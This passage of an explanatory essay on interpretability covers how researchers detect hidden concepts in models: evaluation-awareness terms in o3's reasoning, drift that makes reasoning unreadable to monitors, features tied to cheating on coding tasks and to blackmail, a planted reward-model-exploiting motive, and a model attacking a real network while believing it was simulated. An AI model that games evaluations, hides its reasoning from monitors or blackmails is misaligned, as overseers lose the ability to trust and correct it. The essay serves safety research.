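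"Redwood" also took on a broad meaning. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being tested but attributed the test to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that this might not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. The word appeared more often than "OpenAI" in their five test scenarios.

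Someone who reads "the scoreboard" in a log about a game will naturally assume that it belongs to the game. A program that searches the log for "test" or "grader" may find nothing. The reader has the concept of an outside judge but doesn't know that the model uses "the scoreboard" to mean one. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot these terms.

Obvious nonsense is less deceptive than words that seem to make sense, because readers can tell they haven't understood it. For example, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning that includes the line "Ear illusions" among stray quotation marks.

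Sullivan and Koller explain how such language can arise. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model that reasons in a private code gets the same reward as one that reasons in plain English, as long as they are right equally often, so the reward does not keep words close to their usual meanings. Training a model to imitate written solutions does limit how far its language can drift.

One study compared reward training with imitation training on three small models, using school mathematics problems. It measured how readable the reasoning was by showing parts of it, without the question, to other small models and asking them to guess the answer. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation. For Qwen there was almost no difference, perhaps because it could already solve many of the problems and had less to learn. Reward-trained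 copies of Llama and Gemma also had more trouble following each other's reasoning than imitation-trained copies did, which suggests that each model's use of language had changed in a different way. If so, a monitor trained on one model's private usage might not work on another's. However, the imitation-trained models had an advantage in this comparison because they had all copied the same style of solution.

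Another theorem in the paper states that any limit on drift also limits how much reward a model can earn, but this doesn't show that accurate models have to become unreadable. Sullivan and Koller measure drift over a model's answers as well as its reasoning. Because people sometimes answer wrongly, a model that wrote ordinary English would drift without limit by this measure as it came closer to making no mistakes. They reply that typical human reasoning leads to wrong answers on problems people can't solve, so if a model reasons like that and still gets the right answer, its words must have changed their meaning. But a model could also find better reasoning and explain it in plain English.

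Ordinary words changed their meaning in one leading model, o3, but it is unclear how common such drift is in other large models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours* argues that o3 is unusual and that models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and others write something much closer to ordinary English. One of the metagaming researchers replies that drift happens by default, and that other companies may have trained their models' reasoning to look readable. The companies rarely disclose enough to settle this.

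Even words used in their usual senses can be a poor guide to what a model is doing. Pierucci and colleagues discuss a 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to be in a simulated network but had access to the real internet. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later made it clearer that the environment was real, but this did not reliably stop the model's attacks. Anthropic then revised its first account and warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone.

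### Searching without a name

A search can start from a difference or an oddity in a model instead of a word, for example by comparing the model before and after training. Anthropic used the Jacobian lens to compare four stages of a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Given ordinary requests for code, the model hardly represented words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the first stage. These words were prominent after the model had trained on documents describing ways to cheat, before any training that rewarded cheating. Safety training later made them less prominent but did not remove them. On requests unrelated to programming, the lens showed no sign of them at any stage. The comparison still needed names, because the researchers counted words from a fixed list.

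Other comparisons were harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin an answer by choosing an option it had previously rejected. The token "BUT" then became prominent in the lens, much more so than in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. The finished model still defended the choice in 88% of cases. In another experiment, the researchers told both versions not to think about something while copying a sentence. "Damn" appeared in 82% of trials with the finished model and 30% with the base model. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model was registering its failure to suppress the thought.

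Neither "BUT" nor "damn" is likely to be on anyone's list of safety properties, so comparing models can reveal things that a list would miss. But the lens can express the differences only in tokens. Comparing the activations directly would avoid this restriction, but it would give the researcher an unexplained direction.

Another approach is to record a model's activations on ordinary text and flag later ones that are very different. This also works without naming any concepts, but unusual activations are often harmless. Suppose a system flags 1% of a million responses and catches all ten harmful ones. Reviewers would have to read 10,000 responses, and 9,990 of them would be false alarms. This approach would also miss a harmful pattern that was common in the original text.

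The study of o3 shows a similar limit for words, since a flagging system can detect only the kinds of difference it measures. Researchers can find strange words such as "overshadows" by looking for words that are far more common in a model's reasoning than on the web. But "watchers" and "scoreboard" were hard to find because the change was mainly in their meaning.

Sparse autoencoders learn their features before anyone labels them, which could help auditors find unknown concepts, but they did not reliably improve the success rate in the audit of the planted motive. The autoencoder had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but the agents found none for exploiting reward models. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found in 2025 that agents could succeed at a similar task when the autoencoder's training data included the made-up documents, but not when they were left out.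 Developers looking for an unknown problem can't be sure that their data contain examples of it. Autoencoders may also miss concepts that are rare in the data, since they recovered mostly the common directions in the tests on artificial activations.

The best example of an open-ended search came from the natural language autoencoder. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the autoencoder's descriptions for one case without a particular question in mind, and noticed that the model represented the user as Russian well before it replied in Russian. The references to Russian began before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same pattern in four other languages.

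This led them to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated response, and they later found such examples in the training data. Nobody had to guess the cause before the search began. With a tool that answers specific questions, someone would have had to ask about the user's native language first, and the question itself might have prompted a plausible but false answer. Once the researchers found the cause, however, they could easily describe it in English.

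### Who decides whether a difference matters?

Methods like these still depend on human judgement. Training changes a model in many ways, and someone has to decide which changes are dangerous. It is hard to see how people could decide that about a change they can't understand.

Pierucci and colleagues reply that people can describe what a feature does even when they can't describe what it represents. They propose a way to find out what a feature does, but report no results from it. Researchers would first look for a promising feature in one set of data. They would then choose an outcome to measure, change the feature on fresh data, and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. The outcome could be how often the model refuses a request, which tool it uses, or even whether the first and fifteenth words of a response both contain the letter "a".

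The blackmail experiment suggests that the plan could work. Even if the 28 directions had only had numbers instead of names, the researchers could still have learned that removing them led to attempts at blackmail, which is enough reason to be careful with them. People can usually name actions more easily than internal distinctions because they can see the actions.

But measuring effects also depends on researchers' choices, because they learn only about the outcomes they measure in the situations they set up. A feature might have no visible effect on a thousand test prompts but cause serious harm on a kind of prompt that nobody tried. A good description of the feature would help them predict which prompts to test. The random changes also matter, because a large enough disturbance can alter behaviour whatever the direction represents. This may be why pushing o3 towards "evaluation" and towards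 "deployment" sometimes had the same effect.

The reply is therefore strongest when developers already know which behavior they want to prevent. If a feature with no name makes a model more likely to delete files, they can monitor or suppress the feature, or delay the model's release. They would still have trouble predicting what else the feature does, or how the model will behave without it.
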